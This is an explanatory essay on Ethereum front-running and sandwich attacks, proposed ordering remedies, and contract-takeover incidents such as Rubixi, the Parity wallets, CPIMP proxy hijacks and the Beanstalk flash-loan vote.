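Victims don't behave as if they had agreed to the loss. Heimbach and colleagues cite Mancino and Rezzoli's finding that 40% of sandwich victims move to private channels within 60 days. People rarely go to that trouble to avoid a price they accept, though some victims might have moved anyway, as much of the market did.

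Consent also requires knowing what one is agreeing to. ESMA suspects that many users have never heard of the mempool, and no bill shows them what a sandwich attack cost. The consent defence is stronger when the victim is a professional who knows this and still sends a large order through the public mempool with a 10% slippage limit. But even the professional has accepted only a risk of attack, and may reasonably want the attacks to stop.

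One way to find out whether an intent existed is to ask everyone in advance, and here the answers would be mixed. Nearly all traders would say that a limit is there to protect them. The pool's depositors might be less sure, because an attacker's two extra trades pay them extra fees. Proposers also benefit, since they receive most of what searchers earn. The purpose of the limit is therefore clear, but the pool's purpose on this point may never have been settled.

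Even if a trader and an attacker both fully consented, their agreement would not bind everyone else on the network. In 2021, bidding wars between bots raised fees for people who were not trading. Daian and colleagues also warned of "time-bandit attacks", in which miners rewrite past blocks because the profit from ordering their transactions exceeds the reward for producing new blocks. Heimbach and colleagues could not determine whether anyone had deliberately caused a block to be discarded to expose the private trades inside it.

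## Ordering rules meant to stop front-running

A sandwich attacker has to know about a trade before it runs and place a transaction on each side of it. Some remedies for front-running hide the trade, and others restrict how anyone can order transactions. All of them have drawbacks, usually delay or the need to trust someone, and each adds a new rule that somebody can exploit.

### Sealed orders

Under commit-and-reveal, a trader first sends a commitment, a short code computed from the order and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the order from the code. Once the ledger has recorded the sequence of commitments, the trader publishes the order and the random number, and the contract checks that they produce the same code.

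A commit-reveal scheme works well for a contract that pays a prize for solving a puzzle. The solver commits to the answer together with their own address, waits for the commitment to enter the ledger, and then reveals the answer. A bot that copies the revealed answer is too late, because its commitment comes second. The solver pays for two transactions and waits a little longer, but has no reason to withhold a winning answer.

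A trader may profit from leaving a commitment sealed. Suppose the no-fee pool of 1,000 A and 1,000 B runs sealed orders in the sequence of their commitments. A block producer sees a stranger's commitment arrive and places one of its own before it, to sell 100 A, and another after it, to buy A back with the proceeds. The stranger's order is equally likely to sell 100 A or to spend 100 B on A. The attacker gains 18.0 A if it is a sale, as in an ordinary sandwich, and loses 18.1 A if it is a purchase. If the attacker had to open both commitments, it would make nothing on average. But it can wait for the stranger to open first, then leave its own commitments sealed if opening them would bring a loss.

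The usual fix is to require a deposit, which traders forfeit if they fail to open an order. In this example, the attacker's two deposits would have to total more than 18 A, so every honest trader would also have to deposit about 9 A to trade 100. Larger trades need larger deposits, and a deposit that grows with the order reveals the order's size. Honest traders also lose their deposits if their connection fails, or if a block producer keeps their opening out of blocks until the deadline, much as the winner of Fomo3D kept out other players' tickets.

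### Encrypted mempools

An encrypted mempool removes the sender's choice of whether to open a transaction. The sender encrypts the whole transaction, a block producer fixes its place in the block without being able to read it, and a group of keyholders then decrypts it. In a common design, any *t* of the *n* keyholders can decrypt a transaction together, but fewer than *t* can't. The sender needs only one transaction and no deposit.

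But the sender now depends on the keyholders. With ten keyholders and a threshold of seven, any seven who collude can read transactions early, and any four who refuse to take part can stop all transactions from being opened. Raising the threshold makes collusion less likely but blocking more likely. Early reading is probably worse because it need not leave a trace, and victims would notice only that they kept getting bad prices.

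Encryption doesn't hide everything either. The network has to check that somebody can pay the fee, which may reveal who is trading, and the bot on Base apparently needed only a pattern in past trades. Searchers can also trade without seeing other people's transactions, by sending encrypted transactions that check the pool's price when they run and stop unless there is a profit to make. That isn't enough for a sandwich, because the first trade has to run before the attacker knows what the victim is doing. But searchers can still fill blocks with these speculative transactions, most of which do nothing.

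### One price for a whole batch

In a batch auction, a contract collects orders for a while and executes all of them at the same price. If two people each sell 100 A in one batch, the pool pays 166.7 B for the 200 A and each seller receives 83.3 B, so neither has a reason to pay for an earlier place. If the orders were executed one after the other, the first seller would receive 90.9 B and the second 75.8 B. A sandwich within a single batch earns nothing, because the attacker buys and sells at the same price.

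An attacker can still spread the sandwich over two batches. Suppose they see a pending sale of 100 A and sell 100 A in the same batch, which cuts the victim's proceeds from 90.9 to 83.3 B. If nobody else buys in the next batch, the attacker's 83.3 B buys 109.1 A. But A is now cheap, so arbitrageurs will want it too. If the buyers together return the pool to its original balance, everyone in that batch pays 0.833 B per A, and the attacker gets exactly 100 A back. The victim loses 7.6 B in either case, but the attacker is no longer sure to profit.

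Whoever decides what goes into the batch still has some power, since leaving out one of the two honest sellers is worth 7.6 B to the other. Batching also has drawbacks. Ferreira and Parkes (2022) point out in *Credible Decentralized Exchange Design via Verifiable Sequencing Rules* that blockchains run transactions one at a time, so batching them in a contract adds delay and computation. A trade that waits for a batch to close also can't be one step of an atomic transaction, so it can't be used in a flash loan.

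### Private channels and first-come ordering

Users of a private channel have to trust its operator. Ferreira and Parkes object that such services lack credibility because a user cannot verify that the operator, or the block producers it works with, did not order transactions for profit. The operator has a broker's opportunities to profit from users' trades, but no one audits it.

A first-come rule would run transactions in the order they arrive. Ferreira and Parkes conclude that nobody can enforce it on a single block producer. Messages reach different computers in different orders, so a producer who inserts a transaction ahead of yours can claim to have received it first, and you can't show otherwise. The rule seems simpler, and fairer because nobody could buy an earlier place with a higher fee, but it would encourage searchers to spend money on faster connections instead.

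### A vote on who came first

A network can ask many computers which transaction arrived first instead of trusting one. In *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus* (2020), Kelkar, Zhang and colleagues worked out what such a vote can achieve when some nodes may be dishonest. They did not pursue ordering by sending time because it would need a trusted clock for every sender. Protocols in which nodes assign timestamps are still vulnerable to clock manipulation, according to *Breaking Cycles for Scalable Fair Ordering in Blockchain Systems* (2026).

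Kelkar and colleagues started from the order of arrival. Their first definition, receive-order-fairness, requires that if at least a fraction γ of the nodes receive one transaction before another, every honest node must put it earlier in the ledger. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each send a transaction to three nodes:

- Node 1 receives Alice's, then Bob's, then Carol's (ABC).
- Node 2 receives Bob's, then Carol's, then Alice's (BCA).
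- Node 3 receives Carol's, then Alice's, then Bob's (CAB).

Nodes 1 and 3 put Alice before Bob, nodes 1 and 2 put Bob before Carol, and nodes 2 and 3 put Carol before Alice. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, but no order can satisfy all three. This can happen even when every node is honest. Voting theorists call it the Condorcet paradox, in which a group of voters ranks three candidates in a circle even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

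Requiring a larger majority doesn't help. With *n* nodes and *n* transactions, node 1 can receive them in the order 1, 2, …, *n*, node 2 can start from transaction 2 and receive transaction 1 last, and so on. Each transaction then comes before the next at all nodes but one, and the last comes before the first at all nodes but one. From this, Kelkar and colleagues prove that no protocol can satisfy receive-order-fairness for any γ up to (*n* − 1)/*n*. With 100 nodes, even 99% agreement isn't enough. The result holds when the protocol must process every transaction within a reasonable time, and when a user's message may take at least *n* rounds of communication to reach all the nodes or there is no limit on how long it takes.

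A second theorem adds the assumptions that one node may be dishonest and that all honest nodes must agree on the final order. With these, no protocol can satisfy the rule even at γ = 1, where it applies only if every node saw the same order. The protocol can't identify the dishonest node, so it must treat an order reported by 99 of 100 nodes as possibly unanimous, and circles can form again. But circles can't form if every transaction reaches all the nodes within one round, and if every node is honest, a protocol can at least respect unanimous orders.

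For less perfect networks, Kelkar and colleagues proposed block-order-fairness, which weakens "before" to "no later than". Transactions whose required order forms a circle go into the ledger in the same block and count as simultaneous. They still have to run one after another, so another rule is needed to set their sequence, such as sorting them by their identifiers.

The Aequitas protocols work in three stages. First, the nodes tell each other the order in which they received transactions. Second, they agree on whose reports to count. Third, they draw an arrow from each transaction to those that should follow it, merge any transactions whose arrows form a loop into a single group, and process the groups in the order of the arrows.

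To tolerate *f* dishonest nodes, the protocols need a total of *n* > 2*f*/(2γ − 1) nodes if message delays have a known limit and *n* > 4*f*/(2γ − 1) if they don't. With 100 nodes and γ = 0.75, they can tolerate up to 24 dishonest nodes in the first case and 12 in the second. A transaction may also have to wait until later ones arrive, because the nodes can't always tell when a circle is complete.

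*Themis* (Kelkar, Deb and colleagues, 2021) claims "strong practical protection" against front-running for a later protocol of this kind. The protocol protects traders from a block producer who reorders the transactions the nodes received. But a searcher with a faster connection can still see a trade leave someone's wallet and get their own transaction to most of the nodes first, and an order-fair protocol would have to put the searcher's transaction ahead.

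The exception for circles also permits a new move. Vafadar and Khabbazian (2023), in *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering*, show that an attacker can create a circle with only two ordinary transactions, even if every node is honest. Suppose all three nodes receive Alice's transaction before Bob's. The attacker sends transactions X and Y to each node separately, timed to produce these orders:

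- Node 1: Y, Alice, Bob, X
- Node 2: Alice, Bob, X, Y
- Node 3: X, Y, Alice, Bob

Majorities now put Alice before Bob, Bob before X, X before Y, and Y before Alice. The protocol puts all four transactions into one group, where Bob's may run before Alice's even though no node received them in that order. This small version assumes that the nodes don't forward X and Y to each other in the meantime. The attack can also trap transactions sent much further apart than the network's delays, which would never have formed a circle by themselves. If the protocol then sorts the group by identifying code, a sender can keep changing a trivial detail of their transaction until its code sorts early.

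### Sequencing rules that anyone can check

Ferreira and Parkes looked for an ordering rule that anyone could check from the ledger alone, given the pool's reserves at the start of the block and the transactions in the order they ran. The rule couldn't use arrival times, because the ledger doesn't record them. They call this a verifiable sequencing rule. A block producer commits to following it, and a violation is public evidence that can cost the producer money or damage its reputation.

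Their Greedy Sequencing Rule compares the pool's current reserve of A with the reserve at the start of the block:

1. If the pool holds at least as much A as at the start, the next order must be a purchase of A.
2. If it holds less, the next order must be a sale of A.
3. Once only purchases or only sales remain, the block producer may arrange them in any order.

Suppose the victim wants to sell 100 A. A sandwich attacker would like to sell A first and buy it back last, but the rule puts the purchase first. If the attacker spends 90.9 B on 83.3 A, the rule then requires a sale. If that is the attacker's own sale of 83.3 A, the attacker gets the 90.9 B back and the victim also receives 90.9 B, the same as without an attack. If it is the victim's sale, the victim receives 107.3 B and the attacker pays the difference.

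Ferreira and Parkes prove that, for every user order in the block, either the user gets at least as good a price as if theirs had been the only order, or the block producer would have done at least as well by leaving it out. The second case covers two honest people who both sell 100 A. One has to go second and gets only 75.8 B, but the block producer gains nothing from that.

The same paper proves that for any sequencing rule without randomness, there is a block with three user orders in which the block producer can still gain tokens without paying anything. The proof uses a constant-product pool, though Ferreira and Parkes say it extends to any pool where trades move the price. It assumes that the producer can add its own orders and that the rule doesn't use information about who owns which order. The producer fills the block with identical purchases and identical sales, sees where the rule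 puts them, and takes the most profitable places for itself.

The table applies the Greedy rule to three purchases of 20 A and three sales of 10 A:

| Order | Owner | A in pool before | B paid or received | If alone in the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 20 A | Producer | 1,000 | pays 20.41 | |
| Sell 10 A | Producer | 980 | receives 10.31 | |
| Sell 10 A | User | 990 | receives 10.10 | 9.90 |
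| Buy 20 A | User | 1,000 | pays 20.41 | 20.41 |
| Sell 10 A | Producer | 980 | receives 10.31 | |
| Buy 20 A | User | 990 | pays 20.83 | 20.41 |

The producer buys 20 A for 20.41 B, sells them for 20.61 and keeps about 0.2 B. The guarantee holds for all three users, because the last buyer would have paid the same without the producer's orders. The profit comes from the user who sold, who received 10.10 B but would otherwise have sold after another user's purchase and received 10.31. So the rule protects a user from doing worse than if they had traded alone, but still lets the producer take some of what that user could have gained from other people's trades.

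The guarantee also depends on assumptions that don't always hold in real markets. It covers pools of two tokens, and the case of three or more is unsolved. It takes the price at the start of the block as given, assuming that a different producer makes each block or that producers don't plan ahead. A producer who makes two blocks in a row, or an ordinary searcher willing to take a risk, could sell before the victim in one block and buy back in the next without breaking the rule. The producer can also leave out any transaction, since an outsider can't prove that the producer received it.

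Even so, this promise is stronger than any private channel's because users can check it. It is unknown whether randomized rules could remove the remaining profit.

### What Ethereum has scheduled

Ethereum's developers have mostly worked on harms other than front-running. Their next upgrade, Glamsterdam, includes enshrined proposer-builder separation, which writes the division of work between proposers and builders into the network's rules. The present system, MEV-Boost, requires both sides to trust a relay, and in 2023 somebody exploited that trust to rob sandwich bots.

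*EIP-7732*, the proposal for this change by Monnot, d'Amato and colleagues, has the builder sign a commitment to a block and reveal the contents later, while other validators check that the contents arrive on time. This applies commit-and-reveal to a whole block, and it raises the same question about an option, because a builder may prefer not to reveal a block that has lost value in the meantime. The network therefore needs to make withholding the contents expensive.

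The change reduces the need to trust relays, but builders still choose the order of transactions and can still include a sandwich attack. It is also unlikely to do much about concentration among builders. Sigma Prime, which develops software for Ethereum nodes, called the proposal possibly the best design available. But it objected that the proposal requires builders to put up capital, which makes it harder for newcomers to enter a market that a few firms already dominate.

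Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade was running on one test network by late November 2026. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), developers agreed on 26 November to start it on a second test network in December but set no date for the main network. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* gives late January or early February as the expected time for the main network launch. The developers had cancelled an October test after a security firm warned that the upgrade's new gas charges could change how existing contracts behave. One Ethereum Foundation developer estimates that the charges could affect around 15,000 contracts.

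The upgrade after that, Hegotá, may include FOCIL, an anti-censorship proposal that would force block producers to include transactions they would rather leave out. *EIP-7805*, by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, describes how a committee of validators would publish lists of the transactions each member sees in the mempool. The next block would have to include the listed transactions, and validators would vote only for blocks that comply. The *focil-devnet-0 spec*, a plan for a developers' test network with a target date of 31 August 2026, gives the committee 16 members.

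Forced inclusion would help some of the other remedies by making it harder for a block producer to stop a trader from opening a sealed order before the deadline, or to drop a rival's order from a batch. But inclusion lists only determine which transactions go into a block, and the builder still chooses their order. The lists also draw on the public mempool, so sandwich attackers can read every transaction the lists protect.

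In September 2026 the Ethereum Foundation rated FOCIL one of two "must-ship" features for Hegotá (The Block, *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form*, 2026). By the November meeting, some developers wanted to drop FOCIL and spend the time on protecting Ethereum against quantum computers. The meeting ended without a decision.

Neither upgrade has an encrypted mempool among its headline features. A trader on Ethereum who wants to hide a transaction from sandwich bots still has to send it through a private channel and trust whoever runs that channel.

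## Contracts that let anyone take control

A sandwich attacker has only the powers of an ordinary trader, but most contracts also give special powers to a privileged address, such as an owner, administrator or fee recipient. The code restricts these powers by comparing the caller's address with the one in its records. This check doesn't cover how the recorded address got there, so anyone who finds a way to change the owner's record gains all the owner's powers.

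Buterin's last question in 2016 was about open ownership, which lets anyone who meets a public condition take a privileged role. The programmer may have set that condition by mistake, made it the point of a game or required a majority vote.

### Rubixi's old name

Rubixi was a pyramid scheme that ran as a contract on Ethereum in early 2016. It paid earlier investors with later investors' money, and its owner could collect fees. A contract usually records its owner in a constructor, a function that runs once, when somebody publishes the contract. At the time, Solidity treated a function as the constructor only if its name matched the contract's name.

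Rubixi's developer renamed the contract from DynamicPyramid before publication but didn't rename the constructor. This left DynamicPyramid as an ordinary function that anyone could call at any time, and it recorded the caller as the owner. *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* (Bartoletti, Carta and colleagues, 2017) reports that users who noticed this took ownership and collected the fees. Each call replaced the previous owner, so a new owner had to collect quickly.

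A mismatch in capitalization can also let anyone take control of a contract. *Finding The Greedy, Prodigal, and Suicidal Contracts at Scale* (Nikolić, Kolluri and colleagues, 2018) describes a contract named "Mortal" whose constructor was named "mortal", so anyone could become its owner, destroy it and receive its ether.

Buterin suggested making "owner" a special word in the language, which a contract could set only when it was created and change only through a transfer function. Solidity's developers later added a keyword for constructors, so renaming a contract no longer lets anyone call its constructor.

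### The Parity wallets

Parity Technologies wrote a popular multi-signature wallet, a contract that holds money for several owners and can require more than one of them to approve a payment. To save gas, Parity put most of the code in a shared library. Each wallet kept its own money and list of owners, and ran the library's code on its own records. If a wallet received a call it had no function for, it passed the call to the library.

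One library function set up a new wallet by recording its owners. The developers expected it to run only while a wallet was being created, but they had not blocked other calls to it. An attacker could take a wallet in four steps:

1. The attacker calls the setup function on somebody else's wallet and names their own address as the owner.
2. The wallet has no such function, so it passes the call to the library.
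3. The library has the function, which replaces the owners in the wallet's records with the attacker.
4. The attacker, now the owner, withdraws the money.

On 19 July 2017, someone used this method to take 153,037 ether, worth over $30 million, from the wallets of three projects. Palladino (2017), writing that day for OpenZeppelin, ranked it the second-largest theft of ether up to then. Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017) calculates that the attacker took 26,793 ether from one of the wallets with two calls and 60 cents' worth of gas.

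The setup function worked as intended, but outsiders should not have been able to call it, so a programmer who tested each function separately would probably have found nothing wrong. Solidity made functions public by default. Parity's code also marked some functions as "external", which could mislead a reader into thinking that outsiders couldn't call the unmarked ones.

A group of volunteers then used the same flaw to empty the remaining vulnerable wallets before the thief could. They took more than 377,105 ether and $78 million in other tokens without the owners' permission, and publicly promised to return everything in repaired wallets with the same settings. That promise and the return of the money distinguished the rescue from the theft, but nothing in the wallets' code required either one.

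### The library without an owner

Parity published a repaired library on 20 July. The setup function now ran only if a wallet had no owners yet, which protected every wallet in use. But the library was also a contract, and its own list of owners was empty. HackerNoon's *Postmortem* points out that anyone could have claimed the library during the next 110 days. Sophos reports that a contributor recommended a change in August. Parity interpreted the suggestion as a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a later update.

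On 6 November a user called devops199 became the library's owner and then called its "kill" function, which erased the code. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote in a public report titled *anyone can kill your contract*. Someone replied that the kill had clearly come from the registered owner, which was correct because devops199 had already taken ownership.

The wallets that relied on the library now passed their calls to an address with no code. A call to an empty address does not fail, so checking whether an address owned one of these wallets returned "true" for every address, but nobody could withdraw from them. According to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*, Parity counted 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether, then worth $162 million. Early estimates were as high as $280 million.

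The cryptocurrency researcher Patrick McCorry wrote that only a hard fork could bring the library back (Fortune, 2017). In 2018, *EIP-999* proposed one, with a patched library that nobody could claim or kill. The wallets' owners had a strong case, because everyone knew whose money it was and restoring the code would not have taken ether from anyone.

The fork for The DAO had left many people unwilling to fork Ethereum again. One opponent wrote in the *EIP-999* discussion that Ethereum is "as immutable as you design it to be", and that Parity had designed its wallets to depend permanently on one library. The opponent also asked whether people should get special treatment for having a lot of money. Ethereum did not adopt *EIP-999*.

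### Proxies and the first caller

Parity's wallets couldn't switch to another library, but many later contracts can change their code by using a proxy. A proxy is a contract that holds the money and records but passes calls to code at another address. If the developers find a bug, they publish new code and change the address in the proxy, without moving any money.

The constructor in the code a proxy uses can't set up the proxy. It runs when the developers publish that code, and it writes to the code contract's records instead of the proxy's. The developers therefore use an ordinary function, called an initializer, which sets the proxy's owner and can run only once. The proxy has no owner until somebody calls the initializer, and Dedaub's *CPIMP Attack* explains that the first caller can take over.

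If the developers create a proxy in one transaction and initialize it in another, a front-runner can initialize it first. Nethermind's *CPIMP Attack* notes that audits often miss this, because the code is correct and the mistake is in how the developers deploy it. Creating and initializing the proxy in a single transaction prevents this.

A crude takeover is easy to notice, since the developers' own initialization then fails. In July 2025, researchers at Venn, a security firm, found that someone had been doing it more carefully. Dedaub, another security firm, named the method CPIMP, for "clandestine proxy in the middle of proxy":

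1. The attacker initializes the new proxy first and points it to a contract of their own, which stores the address of the code the developers meant to use.
2. The developers' initialization arrives and succeeds, because the attacker's contract lets it through.
3. Users' calls pass through the attacker's contract to the proper code, so the project works normally.
4. After each call, the attacker's contract writes its own address back into the proxy, so an ordinary upgrade can't remove it.

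Etherscan, a website for reading the ledger, showed the legitimate code to anyone who looked up the proxy. Different kinds of proxy store the code's address in different places. The attacker had put the legitimate code's address where an older kind of proxy stores it, and Etherscan read the address from there.

Dedaub found dozens of affected contracts on networks including Ethereum, Arbitrum and Base. They belonged to projects such as EtherFi and Pendle, though some of these projects had already moved to clean contracts. The attacker had apparently controlled some of the affected contracts for weeks without taking anything, waiting for larger deposits.

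The rescuers had to save as many projects as possible at about the same time, because the attacker might have emptied the others after seeing one repaired. Some of the attacker's contracts also blocked any transfer of more than 90% of the balance, which hindered rescues but not ordinary use. The operation took 36 hours. Rekt's *USPD* (2025) credits it with saving over $10 million.

It did not reach everyone in time. On 10 July an attacker used a hidden proxy at Kinto, a network built on Ethereum, to create about 110,000 counterfeit tokens. DefiLlama's *Kinto Bridge* records that the attacker drained around 577 ether, then worth $1.55 million, from lending pools. That ether was worth about $2.5 million by September, when The Defiant reported that Kinto was closing because the theft and new debts had put off investors.

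The attacks continued despite the publicity. According to MEXC's *USPD stablecoin hack reveals clandestine proxy attack* (2025), someone front-ran the initialization of USPD, a dollar-linked token, on 16 September, two months after the rescue. The attacker waited until December to take about $1 million. OpenZeppelin (2026) included the method in its review of 2025's main security problems, and Security Alliance's talk *The CPIMP Backdoor* (February 2026) put the number of infected projects in the dozens.

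An initializer can also be dangerous when an authorized person calls it. In 2022 the developers of Nomad, a bridge that moved tokens between networks, passed a wrong value to one during an upgrade. The contract then accepted every withdrawal message as valid, and people took $190 million. Checking who may call the function would not have prevented the loss, because the developers were authorized to call it. Rezaei and colleagues trace 24% of the 50 large exploits they studied to failures in a project's lifecycle and governance, such as Nomad's upgrade.

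### A search through nearly a million contracts

Nikolić and colleagues wanted to know how many contracts strangers could drain or destroy. They built a program, MAIAN, and ran it on the 970,898 contracts published on Ethereum up to late December 2017. It looked for three kinds of flaw:

| Name | What goes wrong | Flagged | Distinct programs | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prodigal | A stranger can receive its ether | 1,504 | 438 | 97% |
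| Suicidal | A stranger can destroy it | 1,495 | 403 | 99% |
| Greedy | It accepts ether but can never release it | 31,201 | 1,524 | 69% |

Many contracts pay strangers for good reasons. A lottery pays someone who bought a ticket, and a puzzle contract pays whoever finds the answer. MAIAN therefore counted a contract as prodigal only if the recipient was not an owner, had never deposited ether and had supplied no information that was hard to fabricate.

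MAIAN treats the inputs to each call as unknowns and works out which values would produce the forbidden result in a sequence of up to three calls. It then tries those calls on a private copy of the ledger. Earlier tools examined one call at a time, so they could miss a thief who takes ownership in one call and uses it in a later one. In a sample of 100,000 contracts, MAIAN found 127 that a stranger could destroy with one call and 141 when it allowed two. It found no more when it allowed a third or fourth.

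The confirmed shares come from 3,759 contracts that Nikolić and colleagues checked. The figures for prodigal and suicidal contracts are reliable because the program carried out the attacks on its copy of the blockchain. The figure for greedy contracts is an extrapolation. Nearly all of the flagged contracts with no instruction for sending ether were greedy, but none of the 25 others that the researchers read by hand were. The abstract gives a total of 3,686 confirmed flaws, but the shares in the table add up to only about 3,370.

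These rates measure only false alarms, so they don't include vulnerable contracts that MAIAN missed. It could miss some, for example, because it did not follow calls from one contract into another.

Most of the flawed contracts had little to steal. Only 46 of the 1,504 prodigal contracts held any ether when the researchers checked, and strangers could have taken at most 4,905 ether, about $5.9 million, from all the prodigal and suicidal contracts together. But a flaw in one contract can also endanger money held in others. Contracts holding $162 million depended on Parity's library, which devops199 destroyed. MAIAN flagged the library as suicidal, but the researchers ran their search after its destruction.

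Nikolić and colleagues concede that someone can always argue that a flaw "embodies intent". Intent is hard to rule out in one of their own examples, an investment contract that destroyed itself if anyone made a withdrawal more than four weeks after the last investment. Its remaining ether went to its owner, and the record of who had invested disappeared. MAIAN's definition counts this as a vulnerability. But in 2016 Buterin had recommended giving temporary contracts an expiry date, after which the owner could do anything with them, so that money would not get stuck. The programmer may have meant to follow such advice and forgotten that the owner would need the records to repay people.

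### Thrones and things that are always for sale

Some contracts exist to let strangers take over. King of the Ether Throne opened on 6 February 2016, according to petehumiston, in *Smart Contract Attacks [Part 2]*. Anyone could become king by paying the current price. Most of the payment went to the previous king, and the price then rose. Each king entered a permanent "Hall of Monarchs". If nobody claimed the throne for 14 days, the game started again.

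Suppose the price rises by half each time and the contract keeps 1%. Alice pays 100 to become king. Bob pays 150 to replace her, and she receives 148.5, a gain of 48.5. If nobody pays the next price of 225 within 14 days, Bob loses his 150. Alice can't complain that Bob took her title, because she knew when she bought it that anyone could take it, and she hoped someone would.

The game did go wrong, but for a different reason. Its plain payments failed if the king was a contract that needed more than 2,300 gas to receive them. When a payment failed, the game kept the money and still crowned the new king.

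Atzei, Bartoletti and Cimoli show in *A survey of attacks on Ethereum smart contracts* that the obvious repair, cancelling the whole transaction whenever the old king can't receive the money, creates another problem. A player can take the throne through a contract that refuses all payments. Every attempt to replace that king then fails, so one player permanently holds a title that was supposed to be open to everyone. Letting former kings collect their own money later avoids both problems.

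A more serious form of open ownership comes from the economist Arnold Harberger, who proposed in the 1960s that property owners declare the value of their property for tax and sell to anyone who offers that price. Some later contracts apply this to digital assets, such as *This Artwork Is Always On Sale*, which the artist and developer Simon de la Rouviere released in 2019. The holder sets a price, pays a regular tax on it, and must give up the asset to anyone who pays the price.

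The tax discourages the holder from naming an absurdly high price. Suppose an asset is worth *v* to its holder, who declares a price *p* and pays tax at a rate *t* for the year. If *q*(*p*) is the chance that a buyer willing to pay *p* turns up during the year, the holder's expected gain from choosing *p* is

(p − v)·q(p) − t·p.

The best price is where raising it slightly makes no difference to the gain, which gives

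q(p) + (p − v)·q′(p) = t.

If the tax rate *t* equals *q*(*v*), the chance of a sale at the holder's true value, then *p* = *v* solves the equation and the holder does best by stating that value. If the asset is worth 100 to its holder, and the chance of finding a buyer falls linearly from 100% at a price of 0 to 0% at a price of 200, the holder's best price is 150 − 100*t*. That is 150 with no tax, 145 with a 5% tax and 100 with a 50% tax. Honest prices therefore require a very heavy tax when buyers are common.

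Front-running can let a holder declare a low price without having to sell at it. The holder could declare a price of 1, pay almost no tax and watch the mempool for purchases. When one appears, the holder pays for an earlier place in the block and raises the price to 1,000. The purchase then fails, and the holder can lower the price again. Making price increases wait a day before taking effect would prevent this, since the buyer could still pay 1.

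### Telling a mistake from a game

Someone could republish Rubixi's code unchanged as a game in which players race to take ownership and collect the fees. Taking ownership would then be an ordinary move. Because the code would be identical, evidence that taking ownership of the original Rubixi was an exploit has to come from outside the code.

The published rules are the best evidence of what players agreed to. Under King of the Ether's published rules, players could buy the throne and lose it. Rubixi seems to have been advertised as a pyramid to invest in, not a contest to own it. In March 2016, an Ethereum forum account called Banksy introduced it as a "new & verified pyramid smart contract". "Verified" normally meant that a website had checked the published source code against the program on the ledger. Investors could therefore have found the open function before they paid, but that does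 not mean they agreed to it.

The contract's history can also suggest whether the developer left control open by accident. A function that still has the contract's old name looks like one the developer forgot to update. If the developer had instead renamed it "seizeTheChest" and put a button for it on the website, few people would believe it was an accident. The developer's response to the first takeover is weaker evidence, because someone who has just lost money has a reason to call a rule a bug.

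Whether the person losing control is paid also helps determine if a takeover is an exploit. A new king pays the old one, and a buyer under Harberger's rule pays what the holder asked, so the person who loses the role gets something they had agreed to accept, whereas Rubixi's owner received nothing. MAIAN's definition similarly excludes recipients who have deposited ether. But payment alone isn't enough to rule out an exploit, because a flawed contract might give a million dollars to anyone who deposits a cent.

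King of the Ether also had two privileged roles. Anyone could become king, but the simplified code that Atzei and colleagues print sets a separate owner when the contract is created, who alone is supposed to collect the commission. If a naming error had let a player become the owner, the fact that the game lets people take titles would have been a poor excuse. The designers had opened one role and kept the other for themselves, so a report needs separate evidence of what they intended for each.

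Rubixi is a fairly easy case because its developer, if asked in advance, would surely have said that strangers could not take the fees. The investors might not have cared who collected fees from them. Bartoletti and colleagues classify such schemes as financial frauds, so it's hard to feel much sympathy for the developer, but that doesn't make the open function intentional.

### Votes borrowed for a single transaction

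Many contracts leave important decisions to a vote of token holders, who together can do almost anything an owner could. The public rules therefore let anyone who acquires enough votes take control, and the designers plainly meant a majority to have power. The DAO's critics had already shown how a large bloc could vote to give itself the fund. With flash loans, a person could form such a bloc using only borrowed assets.

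Suppose people have deposited 100 ether in a fund. Each ether deposited gives one vote, which counts immediately, and a payment is made as soon as two thirds of the votes approve it. An attacker has already submitted a proposal to pay themselves the whole fund.

1. The attacker borrows 200 ether in a flash loan and deposits it, which gives them 200 of the 300 votes.
2. They approve their own proposal and receive all 300 ether.
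3. They repay the 200 and keep 100, less the charge for the loan.

The attacker needs a loan twice the size of everyone else's deposits.

Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to stay worth a dollar, lost its reserves on 17 April 2022 to an attacker who borrowed enough voting power to pass their own proposal. Its rules let a two-thirds majority carry out an emergency proposal at least a day after it was submitted. The attacker submitted the proposal a day ahead, along with another that offered a donation to Ukraine. They then borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, deposited it for votes and passed the proposal immediately. Beanstalk lost roughly $180 million, but the attacker kept less than half of that, partly because the attack destroyed the value of Beanstalk's token.

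Beanstalk's waiting period gave people time to read the proposal but did not require voters to have held their votes for any length of time. The emergency rule, instant votes for new deposits and flash loans were each tolerable alone, but together they made the attack possible. A delay between the vote and the payment, known as a timelock, would have stopped the attack because the attacker had to repay the loan in the same transaction.

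Another defense is to count votes from an earlier block. The contract records how many tokens each address held at the end of, say, block 1,000, and uses those balances for a later vote. A person who takes a flash loan in block 1,000 must return the tokens before the transaction ends, so their recorded balance doesn't include them. Tokens borrowed during the vote don't count either, because the balances have already been recorded.

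This stops flash loans, but someone with enough collateral can still take an ordinary loan of tokens, hold them through the end of block 1,000 and return them the next day.

### Votes that somebody bought

Counting votes by token balances at an earlier block doesn't stop someone who buys tokens in advance, because they did own the tokens at that block. It can even make the purchase less risky, since the buyer can sell the tokens just after the contract records the balances, keep the votes, and avoid losing money when the fund collapses. The DAO's rule that voters could not sell until the vote closed at least prevented this.

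Buying control is profitable if the fund is worth more than the loss on the tokens. A buyer who pays an average price *p* for *k* tokens, takes *T* from the fund and is left with tokens worth *r* each makes

T − k(p − r).

A fund might hold 600 ether and have 1,000 tokens that trade at 0.5 ether each. If only 130 tokens usually vote, someone can buy 131 for about 65 ether and outvote them. If the purchase prompts every other holder to vote no, the buyer needs 501 tokens to win. The buyer could pay twice the market price for them, or 501 ether, then take the fund's 600 ether and make 99 ether even if the tokens become worthless. Low turnout makes the takeover much cheaper, but a fund whose tokens together cost less than its assets are worth is in danger even if everyone votes.

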